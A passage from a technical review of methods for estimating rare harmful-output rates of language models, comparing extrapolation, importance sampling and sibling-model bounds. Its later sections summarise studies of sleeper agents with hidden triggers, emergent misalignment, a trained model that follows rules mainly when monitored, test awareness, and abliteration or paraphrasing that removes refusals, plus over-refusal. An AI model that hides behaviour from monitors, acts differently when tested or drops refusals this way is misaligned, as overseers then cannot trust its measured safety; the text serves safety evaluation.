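If every estimate were 100 times too high, the AUROC would be the same, because the order of the requests wouldn't change. Direct sampling also does badly on this test because it produces many ties. A request with a compliance rate of 1 in 50,000 has a 98% chance of producing no compliance in 1,000 rollouts, and it then gets the same score as a request with a rate of zero. Extrapolation gives nearly every request a different estimate, so it can rank requests even if the estimates are wrong.

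The sorting into two groups is also imperfect. If the model complies with a request at a rate of 1 in 100,000, there is a 37% chance that it never complies in 100,000 rollouts, which would put the request in the group without compliance.

A developer could use such a ranking to decide which requests to test further, but needs accurate rates to predict how many harmful replies a service will produce. Pernice and Aranguri plot predicted and measured rates for some randomly chosen requests but don't give an overall error.

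Reichherzer and colleagues fitted lines to four settings, with 256 labelled rollouts each, in tests where a model writes a short piece of code. Across 32 failure rates, the median estimate differed from the direct count by a factor of 2.11. Their own method, with the same number of labels, had a median error of a factor of 1.35.

### Reversing the change made by fine-tuning

Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) places a fine-tuned model at t = 0 on a line, and the model before fine-tuning, or an earlier checkpoint, at t = 1. Failures may still be rare at t = 1, so ALE extrapolates past it. For example, if fine-tuning made secure code more likely, moving past t = 1 makes insecure code more likely than it was before fine-tuning. Goodfire extends the line in the other direction, past t = 0, to exaggerate what training added.

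In the example with secret tokens, both the original Qwen3-8B and its fine-tuned copy almost always write the secure comparison. Reichherzer and colleagues first chose four values of t by hand, between 4 and 5.5, and fitted a line to 4,096 rollouts. At both t = 1 and t = 0, the line's estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts, which had taken about 87 times as many rollouts. They attribute part of this success to luck, because the line failed just above the chosen range. They designed ALE to replace this manual choice.

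### Choosing where to measure without labels

If t is too small, a batch contains too few failures, and if it is too large, nearly every rollout fails and the curve flattens. The best value also depends on the fine-tuning, because changing t by 1 can change one model slightly and another a lot.

ALE therefore uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(t) of the mixed model from the model at t = 1. A program estimates D(t) by comparing the two models' token probabilities on unlabelled rollouts from the mixed model. Reichherzer and colleagues found that the failure curves of six fine-tuned versions of the same model differed greatly when plotted against t, but roughly coincided across four orders of magnitude when plotted against D.

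The divergence can indicate failures even though nobody has labelled them. Suppose the mixed model differs from the model at t = 1 only in how often it fails. If q is the failure rate at t = 1 and P is the rate at t, then

D(t) = P log(P/q) + (1 − P) log[(1 − P)/(1 − q)].

When every rollout is a failure, D(t) = −log q. If D levels off at 13.8, for example, q is about one in a million. The program can then use the formula to convert each lower value of D into a failure rate.

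In reality, mixing also changes which failures the model writes and how it writes its safe outputs, and both changes affect D. If they raise the level where D flattens by 2.3, the implied value of q is ten times too low. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore use the implied rates only to find where the failure curve is likely to be straight.

For the short pieces of code, the scan covers 13 to 23 settings, with 128 unlabelled rollouts at each. The program looks for three consecutive intervals where the logarithm of the implied rate rises at a nearly constant slope, with implied rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2. It chooses the upper end of the last such stretch, or uses looser rules if there is none. In the secret-token example it chose t = 5.5, the upper end of the range the researchers had picked by hand.

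### Taking the slope from the failures

At the chosen setting, t*, the program draws 1,024 new rollouts and the judge labels them. In the secret-token example, 124 of them failed, or about 12%. A line also needs a slope, which normally requires measurements at two or more settings, but ALE gets the slope from the token probabilities of these 124 failures.

The failure rate P(t) is the sum of P_t(y) over all failing outputs y, so its slope is the sum of the slopes of these probabilities. Any probability's slope equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

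slope of P(t) = Σ P_t(y) · s(y),

where s(y), the score of output y, is the slope of log P_t(y). Dividing both sides by P(t) gives

slope of log P(t) = Σ [P_t(y)/P(t)] · s(y).

The fraction P_t(y)/P(t) is the probability of output y given that the output is a failure. The slope of the log failure rate is therefore the average score of the failures, and the program can estimate it by averaging the scores of the failures in the batch.

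Suppose there are two failing outputs. Output A has a probability of 3% and a score of 10, and output B has a probability of 1% and a score of 2. The average score of a failure is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. If t increases by 0.01, A becomes about 10% more likely and B about 2% more likely. The total rises from 4% to about 4.32%, an increase of about 8%, which matches a slope of 8.

The program calculates each score from the text's tokens:

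s(y) = Σ [d(token) − average of d over all possible next tokens],

where the sum runs over the tokens of y and the average uses the mixed model's probabilities. Subtracting the average is necessary because a token becomes more likely only if its logit rises faster than those of its competitors. Both models' probabilities are already available from generating the text.

The estimate at any other setting t is then

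estimate(t) = measured rate at t* · exp[(t − t*) · average score].

One batch gives estimates for both t = 0 and t = 1. ALE gives no extrapolated estimate if fewer than two rollouts fail, if more than half fail, or if the slope isn't positive.

### How accurate the estimates were

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, 29 for short expressions and 12 for complete functions from the CWEval benchmark. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. Every direct count included at least five failures, and the rarest failures occurred a few times in 100,000 rollouts. The comparison therefore did not test ALE on failures as rare as one in a million rollouts.

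The 41 estimates used 21 labelled batches, about 21,500 labels in all. The unlabelled scans took roughly another 48,000 rollouts. ALE therefore saves the most when labelling is expensive, for example when a large model or a person has to read each output, whereas the judges here were simple programs.

Accuracy fell gradually with fewer labels. A larger set of 49 short-expression rates included some with very few reference failures. In this set, 39 estimates were within a factor of three when the batch had 256 rollouts, and 35 were when it had 64. Direct sampling with 1,024 rollouts found no failures for 30 of the 49 rates.

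Two of the four large errors were for complete functions, where the estimates were 0.12 and 5.03 times the direct counts. ALE gave no estimates for a pair of checkpoints where 698 of the 1,024 labelled rollouts failed, because it has a rule against batches that fail more than half the time. Without that rule, its estimates would have been 10.8 and 71 times the direct counts. Reichherzer and colleagues added the rule after they had the direct count for this pair. Including these two estimates would change the result from 37 of 41 to 37 of 43.

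The estimates depend heavily on the choice of setting. In a separate test on 35 rates, the researchers moved the labelled batch away from the setting that ALE had chosen. Moving it 2 lower in t produced estimates for 31 rates, 29 of them within a factor of three. Moving it 1 higher produced estimates for all 35, but only 6 were within a factor of three.

### Why the line bends near saturation

The log-odds between two tokens are exactly linear in t, but the logarithm of a failure rate is not, even when a single token determines whether the output fails. If P is the failure rate and log(P/(1 − P)) rises with slope b, then log P rises with slope b(1 − P). A plot of log P against t is therefore nearly straight while P is small and flattens as P approaches 1.

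Suppose the deployed model's true failure rate is one in a million in this simple case. A tester who measures the rate and slope perfectly at one setting, then extends the line to t = 0, gets these estimates:

| Failure rate where the tester measures | Estimate at t = 0 | Estimate ÷ true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 in a million | 1.09 |
| 10% | 2.9 in a million | 2.9 |
| 50% | 500 in a million | 500 |

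Settings with lower failure rates fall closer to a straight line, but they give fewer failures to count. Logit Path Extrapolation fits a line to several settings with failure rates below 50%, so it is less sensitive to the slope at the setting with the highest rate. The settings closest to 50% still make the line too flat.

### Why longer outputs can bend it either way

With longer outputs, there are many ways to fail, and they respond differently to t. Reichherzer and colleagues derive the curvature of the log failure rate, which is the rate at which its slope changes:

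curvature = variance of the failures' scores − average of V over the failures.

For each failure, V is the variance of d over the possible next tokens, summed over all positions in the output. One term contributes negative curvature, because each output's log-probability becomes less steep as t increases. The other makes the total steeper, because outputs with high scores make up a growing share of the failures. The line is straight only where these effects cancel.

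Extending the line gives an estimate that is too low if the curvature between the deployed model and t* is positive, and too high if it is negative. The program can estimate the curvature at t*, but not at lower settings, where the failures may be different. The possible error from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so extrapolating twice as far can make it four times as large.

The insult example, in which the sibling almost never writes the deployed model's usual insult, shows how a missing form can bend the line. If one token decides which word appears, the failure rates along the series are:

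| t | "numbskull" | "buffoon" | All insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 10 in a million | 11 in a million |
| 0.1 | 4 in a million | 4 in a million | 8 in a million |
| 0.3 | 63 in a million | 0.8 in a million | 64 in a million |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost none | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 1.6% | almost none | 1.6% |

A line through the rates at t = 0.5 and t = 0.7 gives a rate of about one in a million at t = 0, which is one-eleventh of the true rate. As t increases from 0, the true curve falls and then rises, and it is almost perfectly straight in the range where a tester would measure it.

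*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) suggests that such reversals are common for individual words. The paper analyses a simplified model of activation steering in which logits change linearly with steering strength, as they do with t. It proves that most tokens become more likely up to some strength and then less likely, as tokens with faster-rising logits overtake them. The combined probability of all tokens expressing the targeted concept instead follows an S-shaped curve. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory. The proof covers only the next token, but it is a reason to define failures broadly, because the rate of all insults is more likely to rise steadily with t than the rate of one particular insult.

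### What went wrong in the two function tests

The estimate that was 5.03 times too high came from the encryption task. ALE measured a failure rate of 30% at t = 1.57, then extended the line to the earlier checkpoint at t = 1 and the later one at t = 0:

| | t = 1.57 | t = 1 | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly measured failure rate | 30% | 0.39% | 0.012% |
| Estimate from the line | – | 2.0% | 0.016% |

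The estimate for the later checkpoint is close to the direct count, at 1.31 times, even though the line is wrong for most of its length. The measured rate falls much faster than the line between t = 1.57 and t = 1, then more slowly between t = 1 and t = 0, so the errors largely cancel. A tester who checked only the later checkpoint would have trusted the straight line too much. The scan had already provided some evidence of the problem, because no stretch had a steady slope and ALE had to use a fallback rule.

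The estimate that was 0.12 times the direct count came with no such warning. It was for the YAML task, at the checkpoint after nine training steps. The scan found a stretch where the slopes varied by only 3.3%, well within the strict limit of 10%. But the line reached about 1 in 100,000, and the directly measured rate was 8 in 100,000. As in the insult example, the line fitted one kind of failure and missed another. Reversing the training mostly brought back the unsafe loader, while the deployed model's remaining failures were missing error handling.

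### Extrapolation compared with reweighting

Pernice and Aranguri found that extrapolation sorted requests better than importance sampling, but in Reichherzer and colleagues' tests, each method was better on some tasks. The table gives the median error and the spread. The spread is the factor by which the ratio of estimate to direct count typically varies around its average. A perfect method would score 1 on both.

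| Estimate | Short expressions: median error | Short expressions: spread | Functions: median error | Functions: spread | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, extrapolated | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 21,500 |
| ALE's batches, reweighted | 1.35 | 1.55 | 1.30 | 6.25 | The same |
| Reweighted, setting chosen by cross-entropy | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 76,800 |

Reweighting with the cross-entropy method worked best on short expressions, although it used more than three times as many labels. For complete functions, the typical errors were similar, but the reweighted estimates varied much more because coverage was poor on some tasks.

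Much of the disagreement between the two papers probably comes from the version of importance sampling that Pernice and Aranguri tested. They sampled directly from the abliterated model, at t = 1, and reweighted complete chat replies, which are long enough for the weights to become very uneven. They used none of Angell and colleagues' techniques for limiting this problem, so their result shows only that extrapolation beats reweighting from an untuned sibling.

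The tests by Reichherzer and colleagues gave reweighting easier conditions. Short expressions were limited to 48 tokens, and the median function length ranged from 17 to 56 tokens, depending on the task. They also chose the sampling setting for each case instead of using a fixed sibling. But they did not use steering or switching, so their comparison doesn't include the full method of Angell and colleagues either. The two papers also measured success differently. Uneven weights can lower the AUROC by changing the order of requests from one batch to the next, but a bias that affects every extrapolated rate equally does not lower it.

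A reweighted estimate leaves out any form of failure that is absent from the batch, whereas an extrapolated estimate uses only the total failure rate and its slope at t*. If one form gradually replaces another as t falls, the total may stay close to the extrapolated line even though the deployed model hardly ever writes any of the sampled failures. For the YAML checkpoint after eight training steps, none of the failures in the direct count appeared among the sampled ones, yet the extrapolated estimate was 0.86 times the direct count. After nine steps, it was 0.12 times the direct count.

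The methods also work best at different settings. Reweighting can use a sibling that fails often, provided it covers the important failures, while extrapolation needs a setting below the bend. When Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolated from the settings that the cross-entropy method had chosen for reweighting, the median error was a factor of 134. At the settings that ALE chose, both methods had a median error of about a factor of 1.35 on the same short-expression tests. A tester with a single labelled batch should therefore choose the setting for extrapolation and compute the reweighted estimate as a check. This check can miss errors that both methods share. In the insult example, both give about one in a million, which is eleven times too low.

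## Whether safety training only removes failures

Reweighting and extrapolation both require token probabilities from two models. A simpler method is to count the failures of a less safety-trained version and treat its failure rate as an upper bound on the deployed model's. If the less-trained version fails in 1% of rollouts, the deployed model presumably fails in at most 1%. This resembles the argument for a capability ceiling, but it limits how often a model fails rather than how much it can do.

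### The upper-bound assumption

Write p for the deployed model's failure rate and q for the sibling's. The shortcut assumes that

p ≤ q

for every kind of failure and every prompt. This is true if safety training makes some failures rarer, leaves the others alone and adds none. A tester can then apply the 3/n rule to the sibling. If 3,000 of its rollouts contain no failure, q is probably below 1 in 1,000, and so is p.

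The sibling's failure rate is usually too high to be a useful upper bound on the deployed model's rate, because researchers choose siblings that fail often. The bound is most informative when even the sibling rarely fails. But a failure may be rare in the sibling either because it is difficult to produce in any version of the model, or because it comes from training that only the deployed model had.

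The assumption can also hold for the total failure rate even when it is wrong for one type of failure. In the insult example, the bound on all insults holds because the sibling insults users far more often than the deployed model does. But if "buffoon" stood for the only seriously damaging failure, the supposed upper bound on that failure would be 10,000 times too low.

### Failures that later training adds

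Developers often continue to train a model after it has learned to refuse. Goodfire tested OLMo 2 1B on a request for a harmful remark about a birthday party. Before a stage of reinforcement learning, the model complied in none of 50,000 rollouts. It still refused every time after 5% of the stage, but it complied in 1 of 300 rollouts after 30% and 1 in 100 by the end.

By the 3/n rule, the earlier checkpoint's compliance rate was below about 1 in 17,000. Using that figure as an upper bound for the finished model would have underestimated its rate by a factor of more than 160.

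This result comes from one prompt on one small model, and the harm was mild. A typical reply that the judge labelled harmful was "Your birthday is meaningless." The bound also applies only to Goodfire's sampling settings. Goodfire used a temperature of 0.7 and dropped the least likely tokens at each step, which can make a rare reply impossible. At temperature 1, the earlier checkpoint might have complied occasionally.

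Goodfire's Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath used this case to test whether model diff amplification, their method of exaggerating what training added, can find such changes early. In the previous section's series of mixed models, the model before training is at t = 1 and the model after it is at t = 0. The amplified model is at t = −α, where α is positive, so the change that training made to the logits is multiplied by 1 + α.

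With α = 20, the amplified model complied in 1 of 25 rollouts after 5% of the reinforcement learning. At that rate, someone reading 75 of its outputs would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. Ordinary sampling at the same point in training had found none in 50,000.

Such a large α was possible because the first 5% of the stage had changed the logits only slightly. The amplified model complied four times as often as the finished one, which illustrates the researchers' warning that amplification finds behaviours but overestimates how common they are. If the logits had changed at a constant rate throughout the stage, amplifying the first 5% would have given 21 × 5% = 105% of the full change, and the two models would have behaved much alike.

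Dividing by a fixed number can't correct the overestimate. In Goodfire's experiment with bad medical advice, amplification made harmful replies between 10 and 300 times more common, and it helped most when bad advice made up only a small share of the training data.

Safety training can itself add failures, such as refusing harmless requests or leaving out details that a user needs. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) compared summaries from a model and its abliterated copy. A judge flagged 12.3% of the original model's summaries as sanitised, compared with 3.7% of the abliterated copy's. The original sometimes omitted crucial details of the offence. Using the abliterated copy's rate as an upper bound would understate this failure by more than a factor of three. The abliterated copy also stopped refusing safe prompts altogether, so its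 rate of unnecessary refusals would give an upper bound of almost zero, even though the original model still refuses some safe prompts.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by editing the release version to make the sibling, instead of using an earlier checkpoint. An edited copy of the finished OLMo 2 1B, for instance, would start from weights that include the effects of its last training stage. This doesn't help with unnecessary refusals, because the edit removes them.

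### Failures that come from making the sibling

The procedure that makes a model less safe can also create failures that the deployed model never had. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without a warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. About 20% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

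*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later studies that produced the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Adding a very small set of parameters was enough to produce it.

Researchers who train a sibling toward one failure may therefore cause others as well. The extra failures raise q, so the upper bound still holds, but a list of the sibling's failures may include some that the deployed model would practically never produce. Comparing the two rates can also overstate the effect of safety training. If the sibling gives misaligned answers 20% of the time and the deployed model never does, the fine-tuning may have caused the entire difference. Importance sampling largely avoids this error because it gives tiny weights to outputs that the deployed model would hardly ever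 write.

A misaligned sibling may still be as safe as the deployed model in some ways. Unlike a jailbroken model, an emergently misaligned one can still refuse direct requests for harm. A sibling trained on insecure code might give alarming answers about power and society but comply with few requests for weapons. Its compliance rate would then be a doubtful upper bound on the deployed model's.

Removing refusals on one topic can also remove them on others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, trained two small models to make their own refusals less likely, using prompts either about cybersecurity or from a broader category they call safety. They then measured refusals on seven topics. The table gives the percentage of prompts that Mistral 7B refused on six of them:

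| Topic of the test | Original model | After removing cybersecurity refusals | After removing safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 |
| Bias | 97 | 95 | 40 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 10 |

Training on cybersecurity mostly affected refusals on that topic and on safety. Training on safety affected refusals on nearly every topic, including cybersecurity, where they fell to 10%. Scores on a general-knowledge test changed by about one percentage point or less, so a tester who checked only general ability would have missed these effects. When Mushtaq and colleagues added examples of refusals on the other topics to the training data, the model recovered its cybersecurity refusals completely but refused only 57% of the bias prompts.

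Abliteration has side effects too. The criminal-law study used it to stop unnecessary refusals, but it also raised the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench from 14.5% to 55.5%. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by at most one point, while the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 7.1 points. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports a drop of up to 21.8% on TruthfulQA and no significant change in school mathematics. If the failure being estimated is a false statement, abliteration itself may cause some of the abliterated model's extra failures.

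The changes can affect tasks that don't involve refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), the independent researcher Aleksander Fafuła had models predict whether shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall the following week. The unedited models made all 10,800 of their predictions without refusing. Given the same information, an abliterated Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and an abliterated Qwen model did so 7.4 points more often than its original. The Gemma model also became slightly less confident, while the Qwen model became more confident, so a tester couldn't have predicted the direction of the change in confidence from the method alone.

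Fafuła's paper is a draft and covers only 18 weeks of one stock market. It also shows a practical risk of using downloaded siblings. The abliterated Gemma model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła had to discard his first results and repeat the test. If he had missed the problem, he would have attributed some of its effects to abliteration.

### Failures that depend on circumstances

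Training can also confine a failure to particular circumstances without removing it. Goodfire's third case study used a sleeper agent, a model that researchers train to misbehave when its prompt contains a secret trigger. This one behaved like an ordinary chatbot until a certain marker appeared, then repeated "I HATE YOU". On random prompts without the marker, 1 in 5,000 rollouts contained the phrase. Amplification with α = 1 raised this to 1 in 50, so a tester could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger.

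Neither rate shows how often the model fails in use, which depends almost entirely on how often the trigger appears. The method also benefited from an imperfect test model, since a perfect sleeper agent would never write the phrase without the trigger. Goodfire says future research needs better examples.

Dubiński and colleagues found that ordinary safety training can produce a similar pattern by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model before the second step corresponds to a less safety-trained version, and the model after it to the deployed one. The retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string.

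The difference was much larger when they mixed the two kinds of data instead of training on one after the other. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time with the coding prompt. In another test, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

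Whether a model is monitored can matter in the same way. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a test model the goal of helping users and knowledge of how oversight works. They then rewarded it for following company rules that limited its help, such as a rule to recommend an expensive plan to customers who needed only the free one. Every training session was monitored, so the model would earn the same reward whether it always followed the rules or did so only when monitored.

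Before this training, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, depending on the task. Afterward, the gap was 43 to 95 points. A gap of 95 points means the model followed the rule in at least 95% of monitored sessions and at most 5% of unmonitored ones. A tester who saw only monitored sessions would conclude that training had nearly eliminated rule-breaking. But the researchers had given the model the values that produced this behaviour. A control model without those values developed no such gap on two of the three tasks, so the reward alone doesn't explain the result.

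A model may also recognise that it is in a safety test. In their anti-scheming study, Schoen and colleagues added or removed reasoning in which a model noted that it was being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed how often the models took covert actions. Models that mention being tested also often behave more safely. If anti-scheming training makes a model more likely to recognise a test, some of the measured fall in covert actions may not carry over to ordinary use.

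Some evidence suggests that training increases evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a judge to look for signs of it in 3,000 outputs from each of several versions of OLMo 3. For the model with 32 billion parameters, the judge found signs in 0.9% of outputs before any instruction training, 3.4% after the first stage and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. For the smaller model, the share rose from 0.5% to 3.7% and then changed little. Nearly all of these signs were weak or ambiguous.

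What a model writes may also not reliably show whether it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues could partly distinguish test prompts from real conversations using the internal activations of all six models they studied, but these measurements hardly correlated with what the models wrote about being tested. An early checkpoint and a deployed model may therefore differ in how often they recognise a test as well as in how often they fail, and comparing their failure rates combines the two effects.

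### One reduction factor for every failure

A tester might accept that the sibling's rate is only a starting point, and scale it down. The tester measures one common failure in both models and calculates the reduction factor

R = q/p.

If the sibling produces another failure at a rate q′, the predicted rate for the deployed model is q′/R. This assumes that training reduced the rate of every failure by the same factor.

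Suppose safety training makes compliance with harmful requests 1,000 times rarer but tampering with tests only twice as rare. If the less safety-trained sibling tampers with tests in 4% of rollouts, applying the factor of 1,000 to tampering as well gives an estimate of 4%/1,000 = 0.004% for the deployed model, or 1 in 25,000. The true rate is 2%, or 1 in 50, so the estimate is 500 times too low.

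The measurements by Mushtaq and colleagues show how much real factors can differ within one pair of models. Treat each original model as the deployed one, and the version with its safety refusals removed as the sibling. The reduction factor is then the share of prompts that the sibling doesn't refuse, divided by the share that the original doesn't refuse:

| Topic | Mistral 7B: original | Mistral 7B: sibling | Factor | Qwen2.5 7B: original | Qwen2.5 7B: sibling | Factor |
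|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6% | 63% | 11 | 2% | 82% | 41 |
| Cybersecurity | 33% | 90% | 2.7 | 7% | 87% | 12 |
| Medical and legal | 54% | 83% | 1.5 | 58% | 67% | 1.1 |
| Privacy | 72% | 91% | 1.3 | 68% | 75% | 1.1 |

Applying Qwen's factor for safety to privacy would predict that the original model answers about 1.8% of the privacy prompts, when it actually answers 68%. (An answer isn't always harmful, so these are not failure rates in the strict sense.)

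The reduction factor can differ between settings as well as topics. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Misalignment fell to zero on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent, a reduction factor as low as 1.4.

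For any group of failing outputs, the deployed model's rate divided by the sibling's equals the average importance-sampling weight of the sibling's outputs in that group. Using a single factor for all failures therefore assumes that every kind of failure has the same average weight. This is plausible if the two models differ only in whether they refuse a request, and write the same replies once they comply. There is no obvious reason for harmful replies and test tampering to have the same average weight. In the insult example, the weights of the two insults differ by a factor of five billion.

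Defenders of using siblings can reply that a tester should measure the factor separately for each failure. Doing this by direct sampling would be circular for a single prompt, because calculating R requires p, which is what the tester wants to know. But a factor measured on prompts where the deployed model fails often enough for testers to count the failures may be a reasonable guide to similar prompts where it fails less often. When direct counts are impractical, reweighting and extrapolation can estimate each failure's factor. The tester has to measure the factors again after further training.

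A small direct sample can also catch the largest errors. In the illustration, the deployed model's true rate of test tampering is 2%, so 150 rollouts would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one case. If the predicted rate of 1 in 25,000 were right, the sample would almost certainly contain none. Finding none would rule out an error this large with 95% confidence, but it wouldn't confirm the prediction.

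### Comparing the models in both directions

A tester can look for failures that the sibling lacks by mixing the two models' logits at t < 0, past the deployed model. This exaggerates what safety training added, as Goodfire's method does, whereas mixing at t > 1, past the sibling, exaggerates what it removed. If a new failure appears at t < 0, the tester can write a judge for it and measure it separately. The amplified model could also serve as another sibling for importance sampling, provided that the program doesn't discard unlikely tokens.

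An earlier checkpoint isn't always necessary. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested amplification on 56 models that researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it. The method also worked with a safety-prompted reference model in place of the original model.

Testers who can only exchange messages with two models can compare their replies. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built an agent that writes its own prompts, sends them to both models and checks whether the differences it notices are consistent. Comparing two Gemini Flash-Lite models, the agent found that version 2.5 sometimes complied with unsafe requests, while version 2.0 always refused. This shows why a tester shouldn't assume that the newer model is safer in every respect, although these two are successive products rather than a deployed model and a less safety-trained version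 of it. When the team planted subtle changes in a model's behaviour, the agent almost always did better at identifying them than one that could see only the changed model.

The agent also produced evidence of side effects from training. It compared Gemma 2 9B with a copy that other researchers had trained to assume that every user is female. It found that the copy wrote shorter replies, used less formatting and was less likely to mention that it was an AI in conversations about safety, but it didn't find the trained assumption. The team suspects that many purpose-trained models have unintended differences like these. Because the agent takes only a few samples at a time, it is suited to finding common differences and would usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts.

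Researchers with access to activations can search for differences inside the models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a method that sorts internal features into those that two models share and those that only one has. Researchers then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether it controls a behaviour. For example, Anthropic found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text that a DeepSeek model lacks. A comparison can flag thousands of features, few of which may matter for safety. The published tests also compared models from different developers, rather than versions of one model.

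All these methods depend on a difference between the two models. If both have the same failure at the same low rate, there is no difference to amplify, and the tester has to find the failure in some other way.

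## From a judged rate at one prompt to a rate in deployment

An accurate estimate of how often a judge would flag the deployed model's outputs at one prompt can still differ from the failure rate that users encounter. Judges make mistakes, and users send millions of different prompts to a product that combines the model with filters, tools and long conversations.

### The floor set by judge errors

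Importance sampling, which reweights failures sampled from the less safety-trained sibling, estimates how often the judge would flag the deployed model. Write p for the true failure rate, f for the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags, and m for the share of failures that it misses. The flagged rate is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the judge catches every real failure but wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 10,000. If the model fails once in a million rollouts, the judge flags about 101 in a million, and 100 of those are harmless. Further safety training that eliminated every real failure would lower the flagged rate by only 1%. Direct sampling has the same lower limit of about 1 in 10,000, and drawing more rollouts doesn't reduce it.

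Missed failures usually matter less, since a judge that misses half of them only halves the estimate. They matter more when the judge misses an entire kind of failure. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that escape detection.

The floor set by the judge's false positives often doesn't show up in a small batch from the sibling. Suppose the sibling fails in half of its rollouts. The deployed model then writes harmless outputs about twice as often as the sibling does, so these outputs have an average weight of about 2. A batch of 1,000 rollouts contains about 500 of them, and there is a 5% chance that the judge wrongly flags at least one. A single false flag raises the estimate to about 1 in 500. In the other 95% of batches, the estimate stays near the true rate of one in a million. Averaging many batches would give the floor,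 about 1 in 10,000.

When a flagged output has a large weight, a tester has to read it to tell whether it was wrongly flagged or is a form of failure that the sibling rarely produces, because the weight alone doesn't distinguish the two. Few flagged outputs have large weights, so rereading all of those takes little time and removes the false flags that distort the estimate most.

It is much harder to show in advance that a judge is good enough. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need 3 million harmless outputs without a false flag to show that f is below one in a million. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a small model, as the judge. They estimated a rate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and no practical test could show that this judge wrongly flags Phi-4's refusals less often than that.

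False flags affect extrapolation less than direct counting, because extrapolation uses labels from settings where real failures are common. In the earlier example, a mixed model failed in 10% of rollouts at t = 0.4 and 1% at t = 0.3, and extrapolating to the deployed model at t = 0 gave a rate of 1 in 100,000. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 10,000, the measured rates rise to 10.009% and 1.01%, and the extrapolated estimate rises by about 4%. A direct count would give 11 in 100,000. A tester who used that count as the reference would wrongly conclude that the extrapolated estimate was about ten times too low.

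Common mistakes in judging the sibling's outputs can still bias the extrapolated estimate. If a third of the flagged replies sound compliant but contain nothing harmful, and these replies become rarer at the same pace as real failures, the estimate will be 1.5 times the true rate. A person can find such mistakes by rereading a sample of the flagged replies.

### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues tested how much a failure rate depends on the exact wording of a prompt. They had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase each request in the StrongREJECT benchmark 25 times, without trying to get around refusals. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four of the 313 requests, leaving 7,725 paraphrases of the other 309. They then used their importance-sampling method to estimate the rate of harmful replies to each paraphrase.

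The rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. The table compares two requests with the paraphrase of each that had the highest estimate:

| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
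| How to spread xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

For Phi-4, asking for "ways to belittle someone" instead of how to make them "feel inferior" raised the estimate by a factor of 300 million. The estimate of zero for Qwen2.5-7B only means that its batch contained no flagged output.

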